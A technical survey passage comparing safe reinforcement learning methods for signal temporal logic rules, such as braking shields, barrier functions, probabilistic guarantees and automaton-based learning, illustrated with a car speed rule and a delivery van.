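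Full braking always passes the shield's test if the car is within the limits now, because it lowers the speed by b while the limit also falls by b. A car that starts within the limits can therefore never reach a state where the shield has no action to offer, and it keeps the rule on every trip, whatever the agent proposes. (The shield is slightly stricter than φ at the end of a trip, because φ doesn't restrict bursts that start after step K.)

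### Wind, ice and short look-aheads

Now suppose that wind or a slope can change the speed by up to d m/s per step in either direction. In the worst case, full braking removes only b − d, and the condition becomes

v − L ≤ (6 − n)(b − d)

With d = 0.5, the highest speed on the first reading falls from 40 to 37.5. The shield also has to test the worst possible next speed, v + a + d, instead of v + a. If d is as large as b, the right-hand side is zero and the car may never exceed L on purpose, because braking might not slow it down.

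The guarantee depends on b and d being correct. If the designer assumes b = 2 but ice reduces it to 1, a car that reaches 40 m/s on its first reading above L will still be going 35 m/s on its sixth.

The shield must also look far enough ahead to cover the whole time the car needs to slow down. If it only checks whether a violation can be avoided within the next three steps, it can act too late. For example, a car that accelerates by 3 m/s per step might have 33 and 36 m/s as its first two readings above the limit. The next three steps take it only to the fifth reading, so the shield finds no violation and allows 39. Full braking then gives 37, 35 and 33, and the last of these, the sixth reading above the limit, breaks the rule. *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) likewise states that a safety filter that relies on braking to a stop must look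 ahead for longer than the stopping time under maximum braking.

### Changing the action as little as possible

Control engineers call components of this kind runtime assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes them as filters between the main controller and the machine, designed separately so that the main controller can be designed for performance. Some switch to a backup controller, which for the car would be full braking. Others choose a safe action close to the proposed one. If the car is at 34 on its third reading and the agent proposes to accelerate, a backup controller brakes to 32, while a filter that makes the smallest sufficient change holds the speed at 34.

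Baird and Coogan (2023), in *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, make the smallest change for STL formulas with a finite horizon. At each step, their method plans a sequence of future inputs. The plan has to meet three conditions:

- Every requirement that is still open from earlier steps is met. For the speed rule, these are the windows that started up to five steps ago.
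- The formula also holds for the windows that start during the plan.
- The plan ends in a "persistently safe set", from which some controller can satisfy the formula forever. For the speed rule, this could be all speeds up to L, since the car can simply hold its speed there.

Among all such plans, the method chooses one whose first input is closest to the proposed input. It applies only this first input and plans again at the next step. Baird and Coogan prove that if a suitable plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, so the formula holds for all time.

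The condition on the end of the plan removes the danger of a short look-ahead but limits what the car can do. With b = 2 and a plan of only three steps, the car could never go above 34 m/s, because each plan would have to bring it back to 30 m/s by the third step.

The main example resembles the speed rule. A quantity must stay between 0.9 and 1.1, but it may leave that range for up to two seconds if it then stays inside for two seconds. The proposed input would always raise the quantity as fast as possible. With one-second steps, the filtered signal stays at 1.1 for two seconds, rises to 2.1 for two seconds and returns to 1.1.

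Each step of the calculation took about 0.01 seconds, or 0.04 seconds when the time steps were a quarter of a second long. But requiring something to hold "at some step in the window" gives the planner yes-or-no choices, which turn the problem into a mixed-integer program that can become very slow to solve as formulas get longer. The method also needs an exact model of the system, and Baird and Coogan leave bounded uncertainty to future work. They didn't test it with a learning agent, but the proof doesn't depend on where the proposed inputs come from.

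### Why the filter needs a deadline

*Value Functions for Temporal Logic* (Sharpless et al., 2026) describes a general filter that intervenes only when necessary. Each action has a value Q, the best robustness the whole run can still achieve after it. If the Q of the agent's action is zero or more, the filter allows it. Otherwise, the filter picks the action with the highest Q. For a car without disturbances, this gives the same limits as the braking shield.

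The filter keeps satisfaction possible but doesn't always ensure it. Without its deadline, the rule would be "whenever the car exceeds the limit, it eventually slows down". Slowing down later remains possible at every step, so the filter never intervenes and the car can speed forever. So and colleagues prove that the filter guarantees satisfaction when every "until" in the formula has a finite time limit, including "eventually", which counts as an "until". The five-step deadline meets this condition.

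The proof assumes that each action has a single known outcome and that Q is exact. The filter was tested by So and colleagues in a grid world and on a small drone that followed waypoints from a grid model. A learned Q would contain errors, which could let a fatal action through the filter.

### Control barrier functions

Yüksel and colleagues apply a different kind of correction to a learning agent. A control barrier function B assigns a number to each state and is zero or positive exactly when the state is acceptable. To keep it from turning negative, the controller limits how fast it may fall:

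rate of change of B ≥ −κB

Here κ is a positive constant. When B is large, the agent may let it fall quickly. As B approaches zero, so does the permitted rate of decrease, so B never becomes negative. A function qualifies as a barrier function only if an action that meets this condition is always available.

An ordinary barrier function describes a fixed safe region. Li and Belta used such functions to keep a simulated robot inside a channel throughout training, but their logic had no explicit time windows. For tasks with deadlines, Yüksel and colleagues let B depend on time as well:

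B = time left − worst-case travel distance / (u_max − d_max)

where u_max is the agent's top speed and d_max the largest disturbance. B is the agent's spare time. Suppose a charger is 20 metres away, the agent must reach it within 60 steps, and the charger itself can move by 0.3 metres per step. In the worst case the agent has to travel 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 38 metres. With a top speed of 1 metre per step and disturbances of up to 0.2, this takes 38/0.8 = 47.5 steps and leaves 12.5 to spare.

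Dividing the shield's condition by b − d gives the same kind of formula for the speed rule:

B = (6 − n) − (v − L)/(b − d)

At 34 m/s on the third reading, with b = 2 and no disturbance, the car has three steps left and needs two, so B = 1.

When the agent has several places to visit, the method first finds an order in which it can meet all the deadlines. It then calculates the spare time for each visit, allowing for travel between earlier stops, and keeps the smallest of these values from falling below zero. This is why Yüksel and colleagues call their barrier functions sequential.

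### The quadratic program and its slack

At each step, the agent proposes an action u_RL and the method adds a correction u. It finds the correction by solving a quadratic program, an optimisation problem with a squared quantity to minimise:

minimise ‖u‖² + Mσ

subject to: rate of change of B ≥ −κB − σ, and ‖u_RL + u‖ ≤ u_max

The squared term keeps the correction small. The slack σ ≥ 0 relaxes the barrier condition when no action within the agent's limits can meet it. Without slack, the program would have no solution in those cases and the agent would have no action. Because the weight M is large, the program uses slack only when necessary.

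Yüksel and colleagues prove that B never falls below −σ/κ, which means that a visit is at most σ/κ steps late. The bound has two weaknesses:

- It depends on the slack that the program turns out to need, so the designer doesn't know the maximum delay in advance.
- B allows for the disturbance, but the program leaves the disturbance out when it calculates how B will change, and so does the proof.

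Leaving d out of the shield's test would also break the speed rule. With b = 2 and d = 0.5, suppose the car brakes from 33 on the fourth reading to a predicted 31.5, the limit for the fifth. If the wind pushes it to 32 instead, full braking with another push gives 30.5 on the sixth reading, which breaks the rule. A shield that tested v + a + d would have required harder braking one step earlier.

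In simulation, the agent learned to reach and monitor a goal region while visiting moving chargers. In the simpler task, it had to reach either of two chargers at least once every 90 steps, and it satisfied the formula in 99.56% of cases during training. In a harder task with two randomly moving targets and a charger, the rate was 95.2%. Most failures were visits that came slightly late, which may be acceptable for a charger, but being one step late violates the speed rule.

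The method assumes that the agent can move in any direction immediately, without momentum or a delay to turn. A car can't do this, so the method doesn't directly cover rules about its position. The assumption matters less for the speed rule, because the brake and throttle change the speed directly.

### A minimum probability from the first episode

When outcomes are random and unbounded, no shield can rule out every violation. Aksaray and colleagues (2021) instead aim to keep the probability of satisfying the rule above a chosen level in every episode, including the first.

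One approach assumes finitely many states and uses tasks written in time window temporal logic, a relative of STL for tasks with deadlines. The designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, only which outcomes each action can have and which of those outcomes have a probability of at least 1 − ε.

The method relies on a fallback policy that always heads for the completion of the task by the shortest route. Each move succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε, and a slip sets the agent back by at most one move. A slip therefore costs two steps, the wasted one and another to make up for it. If the agent is D moves from completion with k steps left, it can afford m = ⌊(k − D)/2⌋ slips, and it succeeds with probability at least

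Σ C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to m

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i steps out of k. For example, a robot that is eight moves away with ten steps left can afford one slip. With ε = 0.1 the bound is 0.9¹⁰ + 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.74.

Before training, the method removes every action that could lead to a state where this bound is below the target. The agent explores freely among the remaining actions. If none remain, it follows the fallback policy.

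In the tests, a simulated drone on an 8 × 8 grid had 62 steps to collect a package, deliver it and return to base. It earned reward for flying over certain squares. With a target of 70%, it completed the task in 85.3% of 400,000 episodes. In a further test, it exceeded the target in all nine combinations of target and ε.

The speed rule as written doesn't fit this method. A late package can still arrive, but after a sixth reading above L the agent cannot return to compliance, so a single mistake could set it back by more than one move.

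### A gap in the guarantee

Aksaray and colleagues claim to prove that every episode meets the target if the bound meets it at the start. The robot with eight moves to make in ten steps is a counterexample. The theorem applies to this robot because its bound is 0.74 and the target is 0.7.

At first the method removes every action, because one slip would leave the robot nine moves away with nine steps left, so the robot has to follow the fallback policy. After six moves without a slip, it is two moves away with four steps left. It may now step back to collect a reward, because that would leave it three moves away with three steps left, and the probability of making three moves without a slip, 0.9³ ≈ 0.73, is above the target. Suppose the robot always steps back at this point and the step never fails.

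The robot can succeed in two ways. It can make six good moves, step back and make three more good moves, or it can slip once in the first six steps and make no further mistakes:

0.9⁶ × 0.9³ + 6 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39 + 0.23 = 0.62

The fallback policy averages 0.74 only because lucky runs, which are almost certain to succeed, make up for unlucky ones. The method lets the agent explore during lucky runs because their chance of success is above the target. Exploring lowers that chance, so the average falls below the target. The proof does not account for this because it groups episodes by when the agent last chose freely, as if luck did not determine which group an episode belongs to.

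A later method avoids the problem by choosing once per episode. Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, start by using only a fallback policy and measure how often it succeeds. From these results they calculate a cautious lower estimate of its success rate. If the estimate is above the target, the agent follows the fallback policy in a fraction of episodes equal to

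target / lower estimate

and learns without any restriction in the rest. With a target of 0.7 and an estimate of 0.95, it follows the fallback policy in 74% of episodes. Even if it failed in all the others, the overall rate would be at least 0.74 × 0.95 ≈ 0.7.

This guarantee holds with high confidence but not certainty, because the estimate could be too high. It also requires a fallback policy that meets the target from the start. In tests on the same kind of delivery task, the agent earned more reward than with the 2021 method, and its success rate stayed closer to the target.

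The drawback is that the agent ignores the constraint in about a quarter of episodes. This may be fine for deliveries, but few people would accept a car that kept the speed rule on only 74% of its trips.

### Test a controller, then learn around it

Krasowski, Akella and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees Satisfying Temporal Logic Specifications in Continuous Action Spaces*, need neither a formula for the system's behaviour nor bounds on its disturbances. They start from a controller that is already safe and a simulator, and proceed in three steps:

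1. They run the controller from random starting states, add small random changes to its actions, and check every run against an STL formula.
2. An agent learns to improve performance, but it may change the controller's actions only by amounts within the tested range.
3. They test the trained agent in the same way as the original controller.

If a controller's true satisfaction probability were below 95%, it would pass 50 independent tests in a row with probability less than 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.077. After 50 passes, Krasowski and colleagues can therefore state with 92.3% confidence that the probability is at least 95%. Showing a probability of at least 99% with 95% confidence takes 299 passes in a row, and showing at least 99.9% takes 2,995.

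The tests before training don't formally cover the agent while it learns, because they use random changes, which tend to cancel out, and the agent's changes may not. Suppose the agent can change the car's speed by up to 0.1 m/s per step and the controller doesn't correct for it. Over 100 steps, random changes typically shift the speed by about 0.6 m/s, but an agent that always adds 0.1 m/s ends up 10 m/s faster. Krasowski and colleagues therefore test the trained agent again, which gives the final policy a statistical guarantee but doesn't cover the policies during training.

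The robot had to reach a goal and turn away from a moving obstacle in a prescribed way. The trained agent passed all 50 tests, but its average score was only slightly higher than the original controller's, at 0.78 compared with 0.76. The agent could change the robot's speed by only 2 millimetres per second, and it mostly chose changes at the edge of the permitted range, which suggests that the range limited its performance.

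### What the designer has to know

The table compares what each method requires with what it guarantees while the agent is learning.

| Method | What the designer must know or have | Guarantee during training |
|---|---|---|
| Braking shield | minimum braking, maximum disturbance, current speed | certain |
| Baird and Coogan | an exact model | certain |
| So and colleagues | an exact model and exact Q values | certain, if the formula has deadlines |
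| Yüksel and colleagues | bounds on all speeds and disturbances; an agent that moves freely in any direction | limited delay, with the gap described above |
| Aksaray and colleagues (2021) | possible and likely outcomes of each action | a minimum probability, with a gap in the proof |
| Lin and colleagues | the same, and a fallback policy that meets the target | a minimum probability, with high confidence |
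| Krasowski and colleagues | a safe controller and a simulator | none; the trained policy has a minimum probability, with a stated confidence |

A guarantee that the rule will always be kept depends on assumptions about the worst case, and holds only if they are correct. Statistical testing needs fewer assumptions, but it allows some violations, which add up over long training. The tests also don't cover conditions that the simulator leaves out, such as ice.

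### What protection costs the learner

With an exact model, the braking shield does not reduce final performance if the designer tolerates no violations. It blocks an action only when a violation is certain to follow, so the best policy that keeps the rule never needs a blocked action. Bursts that start after step K are again an exception. As before, the agent needs the counter among its inputs.

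A designer who is unsure about the model has to be cautious, which reduces the reward the agent earns. In the drone tests, moves failed 10% of the time. When Aksaray and colleagues set ε to 0.1 and the target to 70%, the drone completed its task in 83.9% of episodes and earned an average reward of 193.9 towards the end of training. When they set ε to a more cautious 0.2, it completed the task in 99.0% of episodes, far above the target, but its average reward fell by about a third, to 130.6.

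Some of the lost reward is due to the task rather than the method. Yüksel and colleagues' agent earned less than an unconstrained one because it had to leave the goal region to recharge, which any agent would have to do to keep the rule.

Blocking bad actions can also help an agent learn. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared shielded and unshielded agents in two small grid worlds, with five training runs each. In one world, the agent could slip into lava. The shielded agents earned high rewards early and had few violations, while the unshielded agent eventually earned a reasonable reward but fell into the lava throughout training. In the other, an opponent chased the agent. Without a shield, the agent never learned to escape, and its reward stayed low.

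An agent trained without protection may also do badly when the designer adds it later. Li and Belta switched their barrier functions on for all the final tests, and agents that had trained with them succeeded more often. Agents trained without them had learned to leave the channel to avoid obstacles or reach goals, and they tended to get stuck at its edge when the barrier functions kept them inside.

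A filter that enforces only part of a specification can also cause a standstill. In simulations by So and colleagues, two agents had to stay exactly two squares apart while each pursued its own goal. The agents blocked each other and never finished the task when the filter enforced only the safety conditions, but they finished when it enforced the whole formula, including the tasks.

### When no action can keep the rule

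A car can start a trip outside the shield's limits, or end up there because its brakes are weaker than the designer assumed. Suppose its first reading is 45 m/s and b = 2. Even with full braking, the next five readings are 43, 41, 39, 37 and 35, so the car will break the rule.

The methods respond differently to such a state. Baird and Coogan's program has no solution, so the designer must provide another action. Yüksel and colleagues' slack lets the agent continue with the smallest possible violation. The filter of So and colleagues picks the action with the highest achievable robustness, which for the car is full braking. Full braking gives a score of 30 − 35 = −5, compared with −15 if the car held its speed.

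Once the car has broken the rule, neither robustness nor the one-off cost for reaching six gives it a reason to slow down. It could drive at 35 m/s for the rest of the trip and still score −5. To make it slow down, the designer has to keep the shield braking until the speed is back at L, and then reset the counter to zero.

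## How do learners cope with long and nested formulas?

The speed rule φ has one short window inside a long one. Many jobs need more than that. Suppose a van starts on a straight road with customer A 1,000 metres to the east and customer B 600 metres to the west. It must reach A within 60 steps and B within 100, and keep the speed rule throughout:

F[0,60](at A) ∧ F[0,100](at B) ∧ G[0,95] F[0,5](v ≤ 30)

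Each step lasts one second, and traffic limits the van's average speed to 30 m/s. B is closer, but if the van goes there first, it arrives at step 20 and can't reach A before step 74, which is 14 steps late. If the van goes to A first, it arrives at step 34 and reaches B at step 88, so both deliveries are on time.

### What makes a formula hard

Long windows delay the feedback. The van makes its mistake at step 0, when it turns west, but the formula becomes false only at step 60. Random exploration also rarely finds the right behaviour. If the van drove at 30 m/s and chose east or west with equal probability every second, it would reach A in time on about one trip in 130,000.

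When a formula sets several deadlines, the agent must choose the order in which to visit the goals. An agent rewarded for approaching the nearest customer learns to go to B first. Robustness doesn't correct this because of shadowing, which means that progress towards B leaves the score unchanged while A has the lowest margin. An "or" between goals adds more routes to compare.

Nesting makes some deadlines depend on what the agent has already done. *TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) includes a test task in which a robot must be in region A₁ at some point between steps 5 and 20. It must then begin a five-step stay in A₂ between 10 and 20 steps later. Stays in A₃ and A₄ must each begin 10 to 30 steps after the stay in A₂ begins, in either order. If the robot reaches A₁ later, all the other windows move later too.

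### TGPO: choosing the times before the actions

TGPO, short for Temporal Grounded Policy Optimization, removes the uncertainty about when each visit should happen. It works in four stages:

1. It splits the formula into timed subgoals and standing constraints. F[0,60](at A) becomes "be at A at step τ₁", with τ₁ between 0 and 60, and the other delivery becomes "be at B at step τ₂", with τ₂ between 0 and 100. Conditions such as "never enter this region" become standing constraints.
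2. It proposes a number for each time, for example τ₁ = 40 and τ₂ = 95. The order of the visits is now fixed.
3. It trains a policy with PPO. The policy receives the schedule, the step number, the number of subgoals completed and a record of any broken constraints. At every step it earns reward for being close to the next subgoal. It also gets bonuses for completing subgoals, penalties for breaking constraints, and the formula's robustness at the end.
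4. It uses the critic, the network that predicts future reward, to look for better schedules.

The last stage matters because few schedules are feasible. Of the 61 × 101 = 6,161 possible pairs of times, the van can meet only 91. Starting from a random schedule, the search repeatedly moves one of the times by a single step. It always accepts a change that raises the critic's prediction V, and accepts any other change with probability exp(V_new − V_old). It accepts a fall of 1 in V 37% of the time and a fall of 5 less than 1% of the time, so it can leave a mediocre schedule but seldom moves to a much worse one.

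Because an untrained critic is unreliable for choosing schedules, only some of the training schedules come from searching with it. A tenth are the schedules that have produced the highest robustness so far, and the rest are split almost evenly between the critic's search and random choice.

The method doesn't accept the van's speed rule as written, because φ has an F inside a G. Meng and colleagues exclude that form, as well as "or". Treating each return to 30 m/s as a subgoal would take 96 extra time variables, one for each step from 0 to 95, and they tested at most five. The counter offers a way to avoid these extra variables, because n ≤ 5 is a condition on each state and could serve as a standing constraint.

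Fixed times also make the reward stricter than the formula. If the schedule puts the van at A at step 40 and it arrives at step 41, it gets no credit for completing the subgoal, although the formula's deadline is still 19 steps away. When the agent must stay in a region, the reward is too lenient, because the rule as printed checks only whether the agent is there at the start and end. An agent that leaves in between still gets the bonus. Only the closeness reward and the final robustness discourage this.

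### How well TGPO works

Meng and colleagues tested TGPO on a point moving in a plane, a wheeled robot, a seven-joint arm, a drone and a four-legged "ant". Each had ten formulas, half of them with deeper nesting. Runs lasted 100 steps, or 200 for the ant, and each result covers seven training runs. There were five baselines:

- a recurrent network trained on robustness
- an evolutionary search over policies
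- a method that follows gradients through the simulator
- a version of Aksaray and colleagues' τ-MDP that stores the whole run
- the flag method, which can't handle the five more deeply nested formulas

On average, TGPO improved the success rate by 31.6% over the best baseline, but the gap varied widely. On the moving point, TGPO succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 84.1% for the τ-MDP. It succeeded 86.5% of the time on the drone and 61.6% on the ant, while most baselines stayed below 10%. For both TGPO and the baselines, the ant's policy only chose waypoints, because a pretrained controller handled the walking.

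The testing procedure favoured the baselines, which had ten attempts from each starting state and kept the one with the highest robustness. TGPO chose one schedule and ran it once. During training, however, TGPO had the advantage of a much more informative reward. Tests on the moving point show how much this matters:

| Version of TGPO | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Final robustness only | 11.7% |
| Robustness and constraint penalties | 46.9% |
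| Robustness, penalties and subgoal bonuses | 49.8% |
| Robustness, penalties and closeness to the next subgoal | 84.6% |
| All rewards, schedules from the mixture | 89.0% |
| All rewards, random schedules only | 80.3% |
| All rewards, critic's schedules only | 53.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from rewarding the agent for being close to the next subgoal, which requires a schedule that specifies which subgoal comes next. The critic's search adds less. It helps in the mixture, but the gain over random schedules is about as large as the typical variation between training runs. Used alone, it makes results worse, probably because it narrows to a few schedules before the critic has learned enough to judge them.

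On simpler formulas for the moving point, TGPO's success rate also stayed high as tasks lengthened to 1,000 steps, while the success rates of the recurrent network, the τ-MDP and the flag method fell sharply. Meng and colleagues offer no guarantee that training finds the best policy.

### From funnels to tubes

Another approach turns the formula into a bound that changes over time, so the agent needs to know only its state and the step number. Saxena, Sandeep and Jagtap (2022), in *Funnel-based Reward Shaping for Signal Temporal Logic Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, set a rising lower bound on robustness, which they call a funnel. The reward at each step is the distance between the current robustness and the bound.

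Suppose a van with a top speed of 50 m/s must be at 30 or below from step 5 onwards. With one permitted choice of constants, the funnel's speed limit at step t is

10 + 40 × 2^(−t/5)

This gives a limit of 50 at the start and 30 at step 5, as required, but the limit keeps falling, to 20 at step 10 and 15 at step 15, so the agent loses reward for speeds that the formula allows. The designer can make the limit level off at 29 instead of 10, but then it drops to about 35 by step 2, well before the deadline. The method accepts F, G and "eventually stay" over single-step conditions, joined by "and", so it again excludes φ. Saxena and colleagues give no formal guarantee.

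A spatiotemporal tube limits the state to a region that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For the delivery van, the tube would be a range of permitted positions and speeds at each step, with the positions moving east to A and then west to B.

Das, Choudhury and Jagtap (2025), in *Approximation-free Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications using Spatiotemporal Tubes*, describe each edge of the tube by a polynomial in time. An optimiser looks for coefficients that keep the tube wide enough and the formula's robustness positive at many sample points. To cover the gaps between samples, it requires

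η + Lε ≤ 0

Here η is the worst constraint value among the samples (a negative value satisfies the constraint), ε is the largest distance from any point to its nearest sample, and L limits how fast the constraint values can change. If the inequality holds, no point between samples can violate a constraint.

The printed condition still leaves a gap because it appears to evaluate the formula only along paths that keep the same relative position in the tube, such as always halfway between the edges. Take the formula G(v ≤ 32) ∨ G(v ≥ 28) and a tube that always runs from 20 to 40 m/s. Every constant speed in the tube satisfies the formula by at least 2 m/s, but a van that accelerates from 20 to 40 m/s stays in the tube and violates the formula. The gap does not matter when the formula consists only of G conditions on single states joined by "and".

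### Rewarding the agent for staying in the tube

Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap (2026), in *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, use the tube as a reward. If the tube is a ball with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at step t is

k( r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖ )

where x is the state and k a positive constant. The reward is positive inside the ball, negative outside and highest at the centre. For a box-shaped tube, they add up the distance to the nearer edge in each dimension. That sum can be positive outside the tube. With equal weights, a state 5 units inside in one dimension and 2 units outside in another still earns 3.

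The method is described as covering all of STL. It can accept φ, but the tube has to fix the timing of every burst above 30 in advance. In any six consecutive steps, the tube's upper speed limit must come down to 30 at least once, or a car could stay inside the tube and break the rule. The car therefore can't wait until it meets a slow lorry to decide when to use a burst. The tube's polynomials also limit the number of bursts. The experiments used polynomials of degree 5 or 6, and a degree-6 polynomial can rise above 30 in at most four separate stretches, so the car would get at most four bursts on the whole trip.

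A trajectory that stays inside a valid tube satisfies the formula, but a trained policy is not guaranteed to stay inside. Because it is trained to maximise a sum of rewards, it may leave the tube briefly to earn more reward later. The controller designed by Das and colleagues is guaranteed to keep the trajectory inside, but it needs a separate control input for every dimension of the state and may require unlimited force near the tube's edges.

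Jagabathula and colleagues trained agents with SAC on three simulated tasks:

| Task | Time to build the tube | Training time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot: stay in one region, then reach another, in 35 seconds | about 1 minute | about 1 hour | satisfied the formula |
| Cart with a pole: swing the pole up, then visit two regions, in 20 seconds | about 25 seconds | about 15 minutes | satisfied the formula, but briefly left the tube |
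| Spacecraft: reach one of two regions, then a third, in 15 seconds | 0.91 seconds | about 15 minutes | satisfied the formula within its torque limit |

On the spacecraft task, Das and colleagues' controller exceeded the torque limit. The cart left its tube during the two seconds when it had to be in the first target region. This didn't violate the formula, because the tube is stricter than the formula requires. Jagabathula and colleagues present the cart's recovery as an advantage over controllers that fail completely at the edge, but acknowledge that a brief exit could cause a collision. They report no success rates over repeated runs, so it is unclear how often their agents leave the tube.

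### Using a formula to stop bad training runs

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues (April 2026) also run several of their hand-written reward machines in parallel and combine the rewards in a weighted sum, so that one machine can describe the task while another guides training.

They tried this on a cart that had to balance a pole while visiting region A on the left and then staying in region B on the right. It earned 1 point per step at first, 2 after reaching A and 10 in B. Some agents stayed on the left and settled for 2 points per step. A second machine therefore ended the run when this formula became true:

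F[100,200] G[0,300](x < 0)

The machine detects when a cart stays on the left for 300 consecutive steps, starting between steps 100 and 200. All ten training runs with the machine reached a total reward of about 3,000, while some runs without it stayed near 800.

The size of the effect is surprising. The formula can't become true before step 400 of a 500-step run, so a stuck agent loses at most the last 100 steps, or about a fifth of its reward. The formula also has a horizon of 500 steps, although Gómez Ruiz and colleagues recommend short formulas for events.

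The framework accepts any STL formula as an event, but the designer has to work out the stages of the task. For the van, the designer has to decide in advance whether the machine should reward going to B first.

### Automata that supply subgoals

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (ACQL; NeurIPS 2025) gets the stages from the formula automatically. It translates the formula into a deterministic Büchi automaton, which accepts endless runs that keep returning to certain states. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must visit two offices again and again. This task needs only a three-state automaton, which returns to its accepting state after each round of visits. Deterministic Büchi automata can't express "eventually stay there forever".

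At each stage, the automaton's transitions towards acceptance give the agent its next subgoals, and its transitions into states that cannot lead to acceptance mark what the agent must avoid. The agent learns from failed attempts through hindsight experience replay, which relabels a place the agent reached as if it had been the goal.

For safety, ACQL learns the lowest safety margin the agent will have from now on, instead of a sum of costs. At each step, the agent picks the most rewarding action among those whose predicted lowest margin is above zero. The paper proves that learning converges to the best policy when there are finitely many states, but the agent may still violate constraints during training.

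The paper compares ACQL with the Logical Options Framework, which trains a separate policy for each subgoal, and with a reward machine that gives shaped rewards. These are the success rates for the simulated ant, over five training runs:

| Task | ACQL | Logical Options Framework | Reward machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach two goals in order | 98.8% | 91.2% | 1.2% |
| Reach two goals in any order | 98.8% | 76.2% | 2.5% |
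| Reach a goal and always avoid a region | 85.0% | 8.8% | 3.8% |
| Avoid a region until the first goal, then reach another | 87.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Visit two goals repeatedly and always avoid a region | 77.5% | 0% | 0% |

The Logical Options Framework did nearly as well as ACQL when the only requirement was to reach goals in order, but it failed when there was also a region to avoid. ACQL was also unreliable on the fourth task with a simulated point, where its success rate averaged 60% with a standard deviation of 54.8, which is what three perfect training runs and two complete failures would give.

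None of these tasks has a deadline. To handle the van's deadlines, the automaton would have to count steps. Combining 101 step numbers with four delivery records and seven counter values gives up to 2,828 states. A computer can easily store that many states, but the paper doesn't test whether an agent can learn with them.

### Fast is not the same as on time

Rewards for closeness to a target encourage an agent to arrive as soon as possible. *Deadline-Safe Reach-Avoid Control Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a reward that treats every arrival before the deadline equally. The agent receives reward for progress on the way and 10 points on arrival, then loses the progress reward over the remaining steps.

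Suppose the target is three moves away and the deadline is step 5. An agent that goes straight there receives rewards of 1, 1 and 10, then loses 1 in each of the last two steps, for a total of 10. An agent that first waits two steps also ends with 10, because it loses its earlier rewards on arrival.

In a second version, a run that misses the deadline totals −10. If p is the probability of arriving on time, the expected total without discounting is

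10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10

Maximising reward is then the same as maximising the probability of meeting the deadline. If a policy's expected total reward is within 1 point of the best possible, its probability of meeting the deadline is within 5 percentage points of the best possible.

The reward depends on the past, so the agent's state also includes the time left, whether the agent has reached the target, and a list of its past rewards, though a running total would be enough. The method covers only one target, one deadline and a region to avoid, so it cannot handle φ or the van's two deliveries.

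Liu and colleagues compared it with a dense reward based on robustness and with a plain distance reward. These are the shares of test runs that reached the target on time and avoided the unsafe region:

| Task | Deadline (steps) | Deadline reward | Robustness reward | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric motor | 15 | 86.5% | 76.1% | 5.9% |
| Electric motor | 20 | 96.7% | 94.8% | 9.4% |
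| Electric motor | 30 | 100.0% | 99.9% | 16.0% |
| Turning a rigid body | 15 | 62.7% | 54.0% | 7.0% |
| Turning a rigid body | 20 | 81.0% | 70.4% | 7.9% |
| Turning a rigid body | 30 | 97.2% | 93.8% | 9.0% |

Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between hurrying and meeting a deadline. This is doubtful because they also prove that if any policy can meet the deadline, the fastest one does too, so an agent that had learned to arrive as soon as possible would not be late. The deadline reward probably helped the agents learn faster, perhaps because they could also see the time left. Hurrying does cause harm when there are several targets, as it does for a van that rushes to B.

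### What the studies allow us to compare

The table shows which formulas each method accepts and how the researchers measured success.

| Method | Formulas accepted | Accepts φ? | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| TGPO | nested formulas without "or" or F inside G | only through the counter | share of runs that satisfy the formula |
| Tube reward | any formula for which the designer can find a tube | yes, with bursts at fixed times | example trajectories |
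| Gómez Ruiz and colleagues | any formula as an event in a hand-written machine | yes | total reward |
| ACQL | formulas with a deterministic Büchi automaton | yes, by counting steps | success rate and time spent near the final goal |
| Liu and colleagues | one target, one deadline, one unsafe region | no | share of runs that arrive safely on time |

None of these studies compares its method with another in the table, and their results can look more comparable than they are. On a simulated ant, for example, TGPO had a success rate of 61.6%, while ACQL's ranged from 77.5% to 98.8%. But TGPO's ant had to meet deadlines within 200 steps, while ACQL's had 1,000 steps and no deadlines.

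Comparisons within a study are more informative than comparisons between studies because only one part of the method changes. TGPO's success rate fell from 89.0% to 49.8% without the reward for closeness to the next subgoal. ACQL's fell from 91.5% to 12.9% without hindsight replay, which also gives the agent feedback about individual subgoals. On tasks with safety constraints, replacing ACQL's lowest margin with a sum of costs cut its success rate from 75.4% to 4.6%.

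## What can go wrong in writing the rule?

A car can satisfy the speed rule φ on every trip and still spend most of each trip above the limit. Shields and multipliers don't correct this mistake in the formula, because they enforce the formula as written.

### Speeding for five readings out of six

After five readings above 30 m/s, a single reading at 30 resets the counter, and the car can speed for another five. A car that repeats this pattern satisfies φ with 83% of its readings above the limit. The designer wanted to allow speeding for overtaking a lorry, but φ doesn't limit speeding to overtaking, so an agent rewarded for distance will speed as often as φ allows.

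An ordinary car could drive this way. If it can gain 3 m/s per step and lose 2, the fastest pattern that φ allows is 33, 36, 36, 34, 32, 30, over and over. The average is 33.5 m/s, well above the limit.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2022) point out in *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* that rules of the form "whenever the condition fails, it soon holds again" don't require the condition to hold for any length of time afterwards.

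φ doesn't limit the peak speed either, and neither does its robustness score. Only the car's engine and brakes do. If the car could lose 8 m/s per step instead of 2, it could reach 42 m/s in each burst and still be back at 30 in time.

### A ceiling and a lasting return

The peak is easy to fix with a second condition:

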